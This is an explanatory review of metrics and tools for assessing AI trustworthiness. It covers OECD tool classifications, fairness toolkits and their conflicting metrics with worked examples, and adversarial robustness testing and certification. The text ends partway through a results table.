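# Metrics and tools for assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems: code-based and procedural approaches

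## What trustworthiness tools are and how they are classified

People use trustworthiness tools to check whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is fair, robust, private, explainable, safe and accountable, and to try to improve it in these respects. Some are software that a developer runs on a model or its data to get measurements. Others are procedures, such as a template for describing a dataset, a questionnaire that a government department answers before it adopts a system, or a standard that an auditor uses to inspect a company. Organisations have issued more than 80 sets of AI ethics guidelines since 2016, according to *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026). Critics objected that these documents named values without telling developers what to do about them, and many of the tools respond to that objection.

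### What "trustworthy" means

A common reference point is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Its Recommendation was the first intergovernmental standard on AI; its members revised the text in 2023 and 2024, and it now has 47 adherents by the OECD's count. It is not legally binding, though adherents make a political commitment to follow it. Trustworthy AI, in the OECD's sense, is AI that respects five principles:

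- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet.
- Human rights, democratic values and the rule of law: AI should treat people fairly, protect their privacy and leave room for human oversight.
- Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those whom it harms should have enough information to challenge its output.
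- Robustness, security and safety: the system should work properly in normal use, in foreseeable misuse and under other adverse conditions, and people should be able to override, repair or shut it down.
- Accountability: those who build and run the system should answer for it, keep its data and decisions traceable, and manage its risks at every phase.

This definition of trustworthiness covers both the AI system and the people and organisations around it, so assessing it requires more than one kind of tool. A tester can test a system's robustness by giving it difficult inputs, but testing a model cannot show who is accountable for its mistakes.

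In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a review of 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) noted that researchers use "trustworthiness" both for an attribute of a system and for people's perception of it. The two can differ, since a fluent but unreliable system may seem trustworthy to its users. The tools covered here mostly address the attribute. Someone must still choose which attributes count, and Mehrotra and colleagues concluded that research favours technical ones at the expense of the social setting in which people use the system.

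### Property, metric and tool

Suppose a bank wants to know whether its lending decisions are fair to men and women. Fairness is the trustworthiness property being assessed, and a metric is a rule that turns observations into a number meant to represent that property. For example, the demographic parity difference is the highest group approval rate minus the lowest. If the bank approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the difference is 0.15. A tool is something reusable that carries out the check. One example is the AI Bias Auditing Tool, a small Python program for beginners that entered the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* in November 2026. The user uploads a table of decisions and picks the sensitive attribute and the outcome. The program then calculates each group's approval rate, computes the difference with Microsoft's open-source library Fairlearn, and draws charts.

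People often confuse the three, which leads to mistakes. A difference of zero does not establish that the bank is fair, because it could approve equal shares of both groups and still turn down the most creditworthy women. Construct validity, meaning whether a metric measures the property it is named after, is a question for every number that a tool returns.

### The OECD's three classes

The best-known classification appears in the OECD's *Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2021) and comes from a working group of the OECD's expert network on AI. The group surveyed existing initiatives in June 2020 and received 75 submissions, about half of them from private companies. It used "tools" to mean instruments and structured methods that others can use to put the principles into practice, and sorted them into three classes.

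Technical tools address the technical side of a specific problem, such as bias or vulnerability to attack. Examples include Fairlearn and IBM's Adversarial Robustness 360 Toolkit, which tests and defends models against deliberate manipulation. Procedural tools give operational guidance. In Denmark's Algorithm Test, for instance, a company answers six questions about bias and six about transparency, then receives recommendations for improvement. Procedural tools also include risk management methods, codes of conduct and collective agreements between employers and unions. Educational tools, such as Finland's free online course Elements of AI, build awareness or skills.

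The technical class includes technical documentation, certification and standards as well as software. The procedural class has its own documentation, certification and standards, and tools for managing product development appear in both. Google's Model Card Toolkit helps developers record the essential facts about a model, such as its purpose, design, training and limits. Microsoft's Datasheets for Datasets is a similar template for the data on which developers train and evaluate models. Yet the OECD lists Google's toolkit as technical and Microsoft's datasheets as procedural, possibly because representatives of the organisations that made the tools chose the categories for the worked examples, including these two.

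Dividing instruments by whether they run on the system or guide people is more useful for comparing how they work. A code-based instrument is software that runs on a model, its data or its outputs and returns measurements. A procedural instrument is a structured process for people and organisations. Model cards and datasheets are both procedural. Software may help a developer fill in a model card, but the card is still a document, and people decide what goes into it. A technical standard is also procedural, because engineers read it and judge a system against it.

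A tool that produces a numerical result is not necessarily code-based. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment calculates a score from officials' answers to questions, without examining the system itself. Courses and games are neither code-based nor procedural tools, since they prepare people to check systems but do not perform checks. Some products include both types of tool. AI Verify, from the government of Singapore, combines written guidance with testing software, so it makes more sense to classify its parts separately.

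### Finer classifications

Other classifications have more categories. In *Risky Analysis*, a study for the nonprofit World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2023) surveyed what they call AI governance tools, mainly those that governments and international bodies publish. They found that some of these tools recommend unsuitable measurements. Their lexicon divides the tools into six types, which map onto the code-based and procedural families as follows.

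| Type in Kaye and Dixon | What it includes | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | General education, advice or factors to consider | Procedural |
| Self-assessment questions | Questions or a detailed questionnaire | Procedural |
| Procedural framework | Steps or a workflow for assessing or improving a system | Procedural |
| Technical framework | Technical methods or detailed technical steps | Procedural, unless code comes with it |
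| Technical code or software | Specific code or programs | Code-based |
| Scoring or classification output | Criteria for a class, or a mechanism that yields a score | Either, depending on what supplies the input |

The classification is not entirely consistent. In their running text, Kaye and Dixon also name six types, but they separate code from software and omit scoring. The types also overlap heavily in practice. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Tool Types and Features Chart* (2023) marks 18 instruments against six closely related features, and only the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights has just one mark. Canada's assessment has three and AI Verify has five. The types are better understood as components that a single instrument may combine.

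*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) classifies instruments largely by who issues them and with what authority. Its eight categories are binding regulation, intergovernmental guidance, national governments' assessment tools, management system standards, professional certifications, consumer labels, technical benchmarks, and corporate toolchains for responsible AI. Only the benchmarks (sets of test items with a scoring rule) and the corporate toolchains consist mainly of code. The scheme is more useful for identifying who backs an instrument than for understanding how the instrument reaches its result, which is where code-based and procedural instruments differ most.

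### What the OECD catalogue contains

The 2021 framework became the basis of the OECD's public database, the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which lists metrics separately from tools. It is probably the closest thing to a census of the field. On 17 July 2025, Papademas and colleagues found 938 tools in it, including 24 trust or quality marks. These marks are labels or certificates for systems or organisations that meet set criteria.

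Most tools served transparency, followed by fairness and robustness. Far fewer served explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. Robustness was among the leading objectives of technical tools, but privacy replaced it among procedural tools. Educational tools were the smallest class. Papademas and colleagues suggest that engineers have concentrated on what they can easily quantify, such as bias or the stability of a model's performance. This explanation is plausible, but a count of tools cannot establish why people built them.

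The ranking needs careful interpretation because Papademas and colleagues used the OECD's labels without recoding the entries, and neighbouring labels overlap. The Recommendation treats transparency and explainability as one principle, and a tool that explains individual decisions could reasonably carry either label. Digital security and robustness also overlap. The study gives defence against adversarial attacks as an example of security, while the 2021 framework lists IBM's toolkit for that purpose under robustness. Labelling may therefore account for part of the apparent shortage of explainability and security tools. The shortage of sustainability tools is harder to attribute to labelling, though the Recommendation gained an explicit reference to environmental sustainability only in 2024.

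The number of entries in the catalogue depends partly on which sources the OECD has connected to it. Anyone may submit a tool. The OECD also automatically collects popular projects from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The chatbot ChatGPT assigns these projects labels such as the relevant principle and life-cycle stage, and reviewers check the labels later. Standards arrive in batches, such as the one Paul Khullar of the Alan Turing Institute announced in *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*.

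The OECD's quality control is light. It states that its Secretariat vets submissions for accuracy and objectivity, yet its disclaimer describes the tools as "not vetted or endorsed". Staff most likely check a tool's description but not whether the tool works. Some entries are hardly trustworthiness tools. In August 2026 the OECD's listing included Amazon Nova Premier, which is an AI model, and a product that detects unusual water use in Amazon's buildings. It also listed GovAI, an Australian government platform, twice, once as educational and once as technical.

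The catalogue's current size is uncertain because the listing showed no total. The OECD added at least fourteen entries between 4 and 12 November 2026, several of them for AI agents, but its policy is also to remove entries that go two years without an update. The July 2025 count of 938 may therefore be out of date.

### The stages of a system's life

Instruments also apply at different points in an AI system's life. The OECD divides that life into seven phases, from planning to retirement, and notes that developers often go back and forth between them. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses nine stages, which fit fairly easily into the OECD's phases.

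| OECD phase | Stages in Kuehnert and colleagues | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Value proposition; problem formulation | The organisation asks whether AI would improve on the status quo, then turns its needs into technical choices |
| Collect and process data | Data collection; data processing | Developers sample, label, link and clean the data |
| Build or adapt a model | Statistical modelling | Developers choose a type of model and fit it to the data |
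| Test, evaluate, verify and validate | Testing; validation | Testers check that the system works as intended, then whether it meets the thresholds for release |
| Deploy | Deployment | The model becomes part of a larger decision system |
| Operate and monitor | Monitoring | Staff record the system's behaviour and respond if it worsens |
| Retire | None | The organisation withdraws the system |

People may use a tool at a different stage from the one it addresses. An end user may read a model card after deployment, but Kuehnert and colleagues assign it to statistical modelling because it describes that work. They sorted 226 tools from the research literature in this way and found that most were aimed at designers and developers during data work, modelling and testing. Few helped an organisation's leaders, or the people a system affects, to ask at the outset whether it should be built.

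The 24 trust marks in the OECD catalogue concentrate on validation and monitoring, and Papademas and colleagues found much less in them about planning or data collection. In the OECD's 2020 survey, by contrast, 56% of submissions covered planning and design, more than any other stage, and at least 49% covered each of the other stages. That survey also included reports and individual applications of AI, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, two later studies of different collections both found little for the planning stage, and they are probably a better guide to what a team would find when looking for help before writing any code.

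### Usability and effectiveness

Usability is how easily the intended users can apply a tool. Effectiveness is how far the tool causes the change in practice or outcome that its makers intended. A checklist that a team can finish in ten minutes may be easy to use but change nothing about the system. Kuehnert and colleagues found that only 36.3% of the tools they reviewed came with any evidence that the creators had checked either quality, counting even a hypothetical case study as a check.

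## Fairness metrics and the software that computes them

Fairness toolkits are software libraries that compare how a model treats different groups of people. They are among the most developed code-based tools, and their arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand. Most of their metrics measure group fairness, meaning that groups defined by attributes such as race or sex receive similar treatment or outcomes. Some measure individual fairness, meaning that similar individuals receive similar treatment.

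*Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík et al., 2023) describes two kinds of harm that such a comparison can reveal. A system causes allocation harm when it distributes opportunities or resources unfairly, as when a model that recommends patients for extra care is less likely to pick Black patients than white patients of similar health. It causes quality-of-service harm when it works worse for one group, as when image software makes more mistakes about women with darker skin than about men with lighter skin.

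### From predictions to metrics

Fairlearn's main component, MetricFrame, takes the true outcomes, the model's predictions and the group labels as three columns, with one row per person. For a model that screens job applicants, the columns might record whether each applicant is qualified, whether the model selected them, and their sex. MetricFrame splits the rows by group and computes the same metric for each group.

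When predictions are yes or no, most metrics are computed from a confusion matrix, a table that counts the four combinations of prediction and truth. In the hiring case, true positives (TP) are qualified applicants whom the model selects, and false negatives (FN) are qualified applicants whom it rejects. False positives (FP) are unqualified applicants whom it selects, and true negatives (TN) are unqualified applicants whom it rejects.

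The toolkit then compares the groups by subtraction or division, and the user can plot the results. Fairlearn can also plot several models on one chart, with overall performance on one axis and a fairness metric on the other, so that a developer can compare each model's trade-off between performance and fairness.

Suppose a model screens 1,000 people in group A, 500 of whom are qualified, and 1,000 people in group B, 200 of whom are qualified.

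| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| True negatives | 400 | 760 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified people whom the model selects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people whom it selects. Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of selected people who are qualified.

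| Metric | What it compares | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | (TP + FP) / group size, lowest rate divided by highest | 50% | 20% | 0.40; fails the four-fifths rule |
| Equal opportunity | TPR = TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.80 | Passes |
| Equalised odds | TPR, and also FPR = FP / (FP + TN) | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.80 and 0.05 | Fails |
| Predictive parity | PPV = TP / (TP + FP) | 0.80 | 0.80 | Passes |

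An employer could truthfully report that qualified applicants have the same chance of being selected in both groups. A critic could also truthfully report that the model selects people from B at two-fifths of the rate for A, and that an unqualified person in A is four times as likely to be selected as an unqualified person in B. Whether that last gap favours A depends on whether selection helps or harms the person selected. If the same model picked people for a fraud investigation, innocent members of A would be falsely accused more often than innocent members of B.

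Toolkits can also give different values for the same failure. Fairlearn's equalised odds difference is by default the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap, here 0.15. IBM's toolkit offers the average odds difference, which Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) define in *AI Fairness 360* as the mean of the two gaps. Its absolute value here is 0.075. Because the gaps are signed, they can cancel. If one group's TPR is 0.1 lower than another's and its FPR is 0.1 higher, the average is zero even though both rates violate equalised odds.

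### The four-fifths rule

The 0.8 threshold for the selection-rate ratio comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, and three other agencies adopted the guidelines in August 1978. Federal agencies will generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). An employer can answer that evidence by validating the procedure, for example by showing that test scores predict job performance, so a ratio of 0.40 is grounds for an inquiry but is not conclusive.

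The guidelines also let agencies disregard some ratios below 0.8 and pursue some above it, because statistical and practical significance count as well as the ratio. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.60, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. If it hires 50% of 10,000 men and 41% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82, which passes, but 900 fewer women get jobs. A program that only checks whether the ratio exceeds 0.8 misses both kinds of exception.

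The ratio also depends on whether the analyst compares acceptance rates or rejection rates. Acceptance rates of 98% and 90% give a ratio of 0.92, but the corresponding rejection rates are 2% and 10%, so one group is rejected five times as often as the other.

The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how existing discrimination law may apply to hiring tools that use AI. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact (unequal results without proof of intent) are unconstitutional because they press employers to discriminate by race. The OPM, the federal personnel office, then removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations.

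The EEOC itself plans to rescind them. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists November 2026 as the projected date for final action and January 2027 as the date it would take effect. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims under the underlying statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, and some places, including New York City, require bias audits of automated hiring tools.

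The four-fifths rule is losing official backing in federal enforcement, though it remains a default in software. Weerts and colleagues deliberately keep legal terms out of Fairlearn's documentation because fairness metrics and discrimination law are different things. AI Fairness 360, by contrast, calls its selection-rate ratio "disparate impact", which encourages users to treat the ratio as a legal finding.

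### Why the metrics conflict

The worked example fails equalised odds because of arithmetic, and a better programmer could not have avoided it while keeping the other results. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p are qualified. This share is the group's base rate, or prevalence. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of qualified people whom the model rejects, so FNR = 1 − TPR. The derivation takes three steps:

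1. The number of true positives is TP = pN × (1 − FNR).
2. Since PPV = TP / (TP + FP), the number of false positives is FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
3. The group has (1 − p)N unqualified people. Dividing FP by that number gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the example, PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, so only p/(1 − p) can differ. It is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B. The false positive rate is therefore 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 in group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 in group B.

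*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this identity to prove that when base rates differ between groups, an instrument with predictive parity cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as an instrument that produces no false positives.

The proof explained a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to receive a high-risk label. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that the data supported both claims at the thresholds in dispute.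 The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool that satisfied Northpointe's criterion had to violate ProPublica's.

The choice between the criteria can affect how severely people are punished. Chouldechova considered a policy under which high-risk defendants receive a maximum penalty and everyone else a minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups equals the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. A tool whose high-risk labels are equally accurate for both groups can still lead to higher average penalties for people in one group who do not reoffend.

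Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that have not yet become yes-or-no decisions. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.3, 30% turn out to be positive cases.
- Balance for the positive class: people who are positive cases receive the same average score in each group.
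- Balance for the negative class: people who are negative cases receive the same average score in each group.

All three conditions can hold exactly only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, so replacing the algorithm with a judge or a loan officer would not remove the conflict.

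These proofs mean that someone has to decide which errors matter most, and the trade-offs of each choice can be calculated. Some pairs of metrics are still compatible. The worked example satisfies both equal opportunity and predictive parity despite very different base rates. A biased model can also still be improved.

The model could equalise the odds in the example, while keeping the true positive rate at 0.8, by selecting 160 unqualified people from B instead of 40. Precision in B would then fall to 50%. B's selection rate would rise to 32%, which is 0.64 times A's rate and still fails the four-fifths rule. To meet that rule with A unchanged, the model would have to select at least 400 people from B, although only 200 people in B are qualified.

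### Three toolkits compared

AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and Aequitas are open-source toolkits that appeared in 2018. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) designed Aequitas so that policymakers as well as programmers could examine a model. The other two toolkits put more weight on changing the model.

| | AI Fairness 360 | Fairlearn | Aequitas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | IBM | Microsoft; independent governance since 2021 | University of Chicago |
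| Metrics | More than 71, for data and models, including individual fairness | Any performance metric by group, plus ready-made fairness metrics | Selection and error rates, as ratios to a reference group |
| Mitigation at launch or in the 2023 description | Nine methods | Methods for use before, during and after training | None |
| Main intended users | Fairness researchers and industry data scientists | Data scientists | Data scientists and policymakers |

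The designs reflect those audiences. AI Fairness 360 wraps data in an object that records which groups are historically privileged and which outcome is favourable. Each mitigation method turns one such object into another, so researchers can chain and compare methods. A separate component explains what each metric means. Fairlearn follows the conventions of scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, and its user guide includes lessons on the social context of fairness.

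Aequitas adds a web page where people who do not program can upload data. Early testers complained that they could not relate its many metrics to their problem, so Saleiro and colleagues designed a "fairness tree". Users answer questions, such as whether an intervention will help or hurt people, and are led to suitable metrics. These focus on false positives for harmful interventions and false negatives for helpful ones.

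Mitigation methods can act before, during or after training. Before training, Fairlearn's CorrelationRemover transforms the input data to remove linear correlation with the group label. During training, one method maximizes accuracy subject to a limit on a disparity, such as the difference in false negative rates. Another trains two neural networks together. The first makes the prediction, the second predicts the person's group from the first's output, and the first is trained to make the second less accurate. After training, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer gives each group its own cut-off score. The developer need not retrain the model, but this method by design treats people with the same score differently depending on their group. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-offs on employment tests by race or sex.

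A mitigation method can also reach equality by making things worse for the better-off group. In the worked example, cutting A's selections from 500 to 250 would satisfy the four-fifths rule, but no one in B would gain and at least 150 qualified people in A would be rejected. Oracle's *Release Notes* for its Guardian AI toolkit record a change in April 2024 to avoid this "levelling down". Developers who use mitigation should therefore look at each group's rates as well as the gap between them.

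Fairlearn is more actively maintained than IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360). The *fairlearn* page on piwheels, a Python package index, lists version 0.13.0 in October 2025 and 0.14.0 in June 2026, and Fairlearn's *Installation and version guide* already covers 0.15.0. The last version on piwheels' *aif360* page is 0.6.1, from April 2024, and PyPI, the main Python index, still offered that version in May 2026. In June 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *AI Fairness 360 (AIF360)* page showed 210 open issues and no new code for more than a year.

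Aequitas Flow, a 2024 extension of Aequitas, added mitigation methods. Fairlearn is probably the safest of the three for a new project that needs routine measurement. AI Fairness 360 remains useful as a broad collection of published methods, but its users will probably have to fix compatibility problems themselves.

### Where the measurements break down

Every group metric requires group labels, which many organisations do not have. A lender, for example, may never have asked applicants about race. Analysts sometimes guess it from names and addresses, but errors in the guesses affect the fairness metric. The shortage could grow in US hiring, because the EEOC has proposed to drop the Uniform Guidelines' requirement that employers keep selection records by race, sex and ethnic group. An employer that stopped collecting this data could no longer compute even the selection-rate ratio.

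True outcomes are often harder to obtain. A bank learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but it never learns whether those it rejected would have. It can calculate precision from its own records but not the true positive rate, so it cannot test directly for equal opportunity. Even a complete outcome column may measure the wrong thing. Studies of COMPAS count a new arrest as reoffending, so if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the base rate is biased. A toolkit cannot detect this bias from the three columns it receives.

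Fairness metrics are unreliable for small subgroups. With 500 qualified people in a group, a true positive rate of 0.80 has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. With 20, the margin is about 18 points. Groups shrink quickly when attributes are combined. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 subgroups, which average 25 people each in a sample of 1,000. The gap between the highest and lowest rates also tends to widen as subgroups multiply, even if the model treats everyone alike, because extreme rates become more likely by chance. Fairlearn's guide now has sections on intersecting groups and on confidence intervals, which help users recognise the problem but do not make up for the lack of data.

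The choice of metric can mislead even careful analysts, as Saleiro and colleagues' audits show. One of their models helped a large US city choose 150 people, out of about 400,000, for support intended to keep them out of the criminal justice system. Because the support was helpful, they looked for groups that the model missed, using the false omission rate, FN / (FN + TN), the share of unselected people who returned to the system. The rate was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people, and they treated the ratio of 1.6 as a sign of bias.

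Yet the model selected African Americans at about twice the white rate. With only 150 places, almost everyone went unselected, so each group's false omission rate was close to its base rate no matter whom the model selected. The published figures imply that the data included roughly 90,000 African Americans. Giving them all 150 places would have lowered their false omission rate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

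Whether a system appears to have improved can also depend on whether disparity is measured as a ratio or a difference. In another audit by Saleiro and colleagues, a model predicted which HIV patients would drop out of care. The clinic's rule-based alternative had false omission rates of 10% for men and 6.4% for women, and the model reduced these to 8.9% and 5.7%. The difference between the sexes fell from 3.6 to 3.2 percentage points, but the ratio, which is how Aequitas defines disparity, stayed at about 1.56. Saleiro and colleagues still called the model less biased. The comparison was worth making, since the model had lower error rates for both sexes. Between white and African American patients, the ratio fell from about 1.39 to 1.19.

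Researchers add to the confusion by using the same name for different metrics. Chouldechova uses "statistical parity" to mean equal selection rates, as most researchers do. Saleiro and colleagues use it to mean that each group makes up an equal share of the selected pool, which requires selecting members of smaller groups at a higher rate. Two evaluators could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether the same model satisfies "statistical parity".

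### Bias in free text

A language model that writes a story or answers a medical question returns text, so there is no yes-or-no prediction to enter in a confusion matrix. The evaluator first has to turn the text into a number. For example, in March 2025 Oracle added metrics to Guardian AI that compare how often a language model produces toxic text about different groups of people. The comparison resembles a selection-rate ratio, with toxic output in place of selection. If the classifier that labels text as toxic errs more often on text about one group, its errors will look like bias in the language model. A model that produces no toxic text about any group could also pass while giving some groups worse advice.

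Many bias tests avoid the difficulty by asking for very short answers, such as which pronoun goes with an occupation. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) checked whether such tests predict bias in longer, more realistic writing. It took three standard metrics of gender and occupation bias and built equivalents for three uses: children's bedtime stories, descriptions of imagined users, and exercises for people learning English. The standard scores had no significant correlation with the realistic ones. The model that was least biased on the short tests was also least biased in realistic use no more often than would be expected by chance.

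This evidence covers one type of bias, and tests of other types may predict better. Still, it is a good reason not to choose a product's model by a short-answer bias score alone. If a language model screens job applications, a developer can record whether it shortlists each applicant and apply the ordinary group metrics to those decisions. If the product's output is prose, evaluators need samples from the task itself and must decide beforehand which differences between groups would count as harm.

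## Software tests of robustness, privacy and explanations

Tests of robustness, privacy and explanations need access to the model itself, because the tester feeds it chosen or altered inputs and observes the outputs. Fairness toolkits, by contrast, work from a record of the model's past decisions. A robustness test searches for small changes to an input that cause the model to make an error. A privacy test looks for signs in the outputs that a particular record was in the training data. An explanation method alters or removes parts of an input to estimate how much each part contributed to the output. The results depend on the tester's choices as well as on the model, and a poor choice usually makes the model look better than it is.

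### Accuracy under attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it, although its content looks the same to a person. To measure resistance to such changes, the tester sets a limit on their size. A common limit for images, written 8/255, lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every change within the limit.

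Nobody can try every change to an input, and calculating exact robust accuracy is infeasible for large networks. Testers instead run an attack, a program that searches for a change that causes an error. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack finds a change that causes an error for 150 of those 900. The tester reports a robust accuracy of 75%. A stronger attack that succeeds on 300 would lower the figure to 60% for the same model.

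Weak attacks have led many papers to overestimate the robustness of their models. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) retested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers that proposed robust models. Their combined test, AutoAttack, gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

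A model can pass a robustness test without being robust, and one cause is numerical rounding. Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how the model's error changes as each pixel changes. When the model is extremely confident, the gradient can round to zero, which stalls the search. Multiplying a classifier's raw scores by a constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and needs no tuning by the user. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test, and it misses some weaknesses. Some defences use an image generator to clean each input before classification. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that one of them, GDMP, had robust accuracy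 of 75.59% under an attack that approximates the gradient and 24.06% under one that uses the full gradient. AutoAttack was also less successful against such defences than an attack designed to handle their randomness.

### Certified radii

A certificate proves that no change below a certain size can alter the prediction, so it does not depend on the choice of attack. It gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. Randomised smoothing was the first certification method to work on large image classifiers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves a tight robustness guarantee for it.

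The method turns any classifier into a "smoothed" one. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Let pA be the probability of the most common class under this noise and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer cannot change as long as the alteration is smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

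Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Altering the input shifts all its noisy copies together. Cohen and colleagues showed that, among all classifiers that return the top class with probability pA, the one most vulnerable to this shift has a flat boundary at right angles to it. For that classifier, an alteration of size d reduces the top class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). If d is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), this probability stays above one half, so the answer stays the same. No better guarantee is possible from pA and pB alone.

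The tester must estimate pA by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 more to calculate a lower confidence limit for pA, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the limit is slightly below 0.9 and the radius falls from 0.64 to about 0.63. Even if every copy agrees, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses this estimation step, using a variant that averages the classifier's scores instead of counting votes.

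Certification reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correct within a radius of 0.5, with a model whose ordinary accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3.0, they certified 12%, and ordinary accuracy fell to 44%. Certifying each image took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time. Later work has improved on these accuracies, but a developer who wants the guarantee must still deploy the smoothed classifier, which runs the underlying model many times for each prediction.

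A certified radius is also hard to compare with a limit such as 8/255, which applies to each colour value separately. The radius measures total change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An alteration of size 0.64 could change one value by 163 steps out of 255. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in a typical ImageNet input, it changes each by less than half a step. The usual attack test on ImageNet allows every value to change by up to four steps, for a total change of up to about 6.1. A buyer who sees a certificate and an attack score for the same model should therefore check whether they cover the same changes.

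### Robustness toolkits and current results

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a Python library of attacks and defences that IBM released in 2018. The OECD's 2021 framework lists it as the Adversarial Robustness 360 Toolkit. Its founding paper, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), describes separate modules for attacks, defences, detection and metrics, which a developer can combine.

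*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20*, now hosted by LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's AI and data arm, lists four threats that it covers: evasion (altered inputs), poisoning (corrupted training data), extraction (copying a model) and inference (learning about the training data). It handles tables, audio and video as well as images, so it suits a company testing its own product. The latest release on pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page is 1.20.1, from July 2025. Because users choose the attacks and settings, knowing that a system was tested with ART reveals little about how hard the test was.

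RobustBench, a public leaderboard, removes most of that choice by applying AutoAttack to every model under fixed limits and rerunning the evaluation independently of the model's developers. Croce and colleagues excluded three kinds of model that tend to defeat standard attacks without being more robust: those whose gradients are zero, those that give random answers, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each input. AutoAttack also flags results that look unreliable. On the RobustBench website, the maintainers invite outsiders to try attacks adapted to a particular model, and the leaderboard records the lowest accuracy under attack that anyone finds.

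Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 robust models on four of its leaderboards with ordinary image classifiers. The top entries were as follows.

| Test images | Limit on change | Robust accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 per value | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
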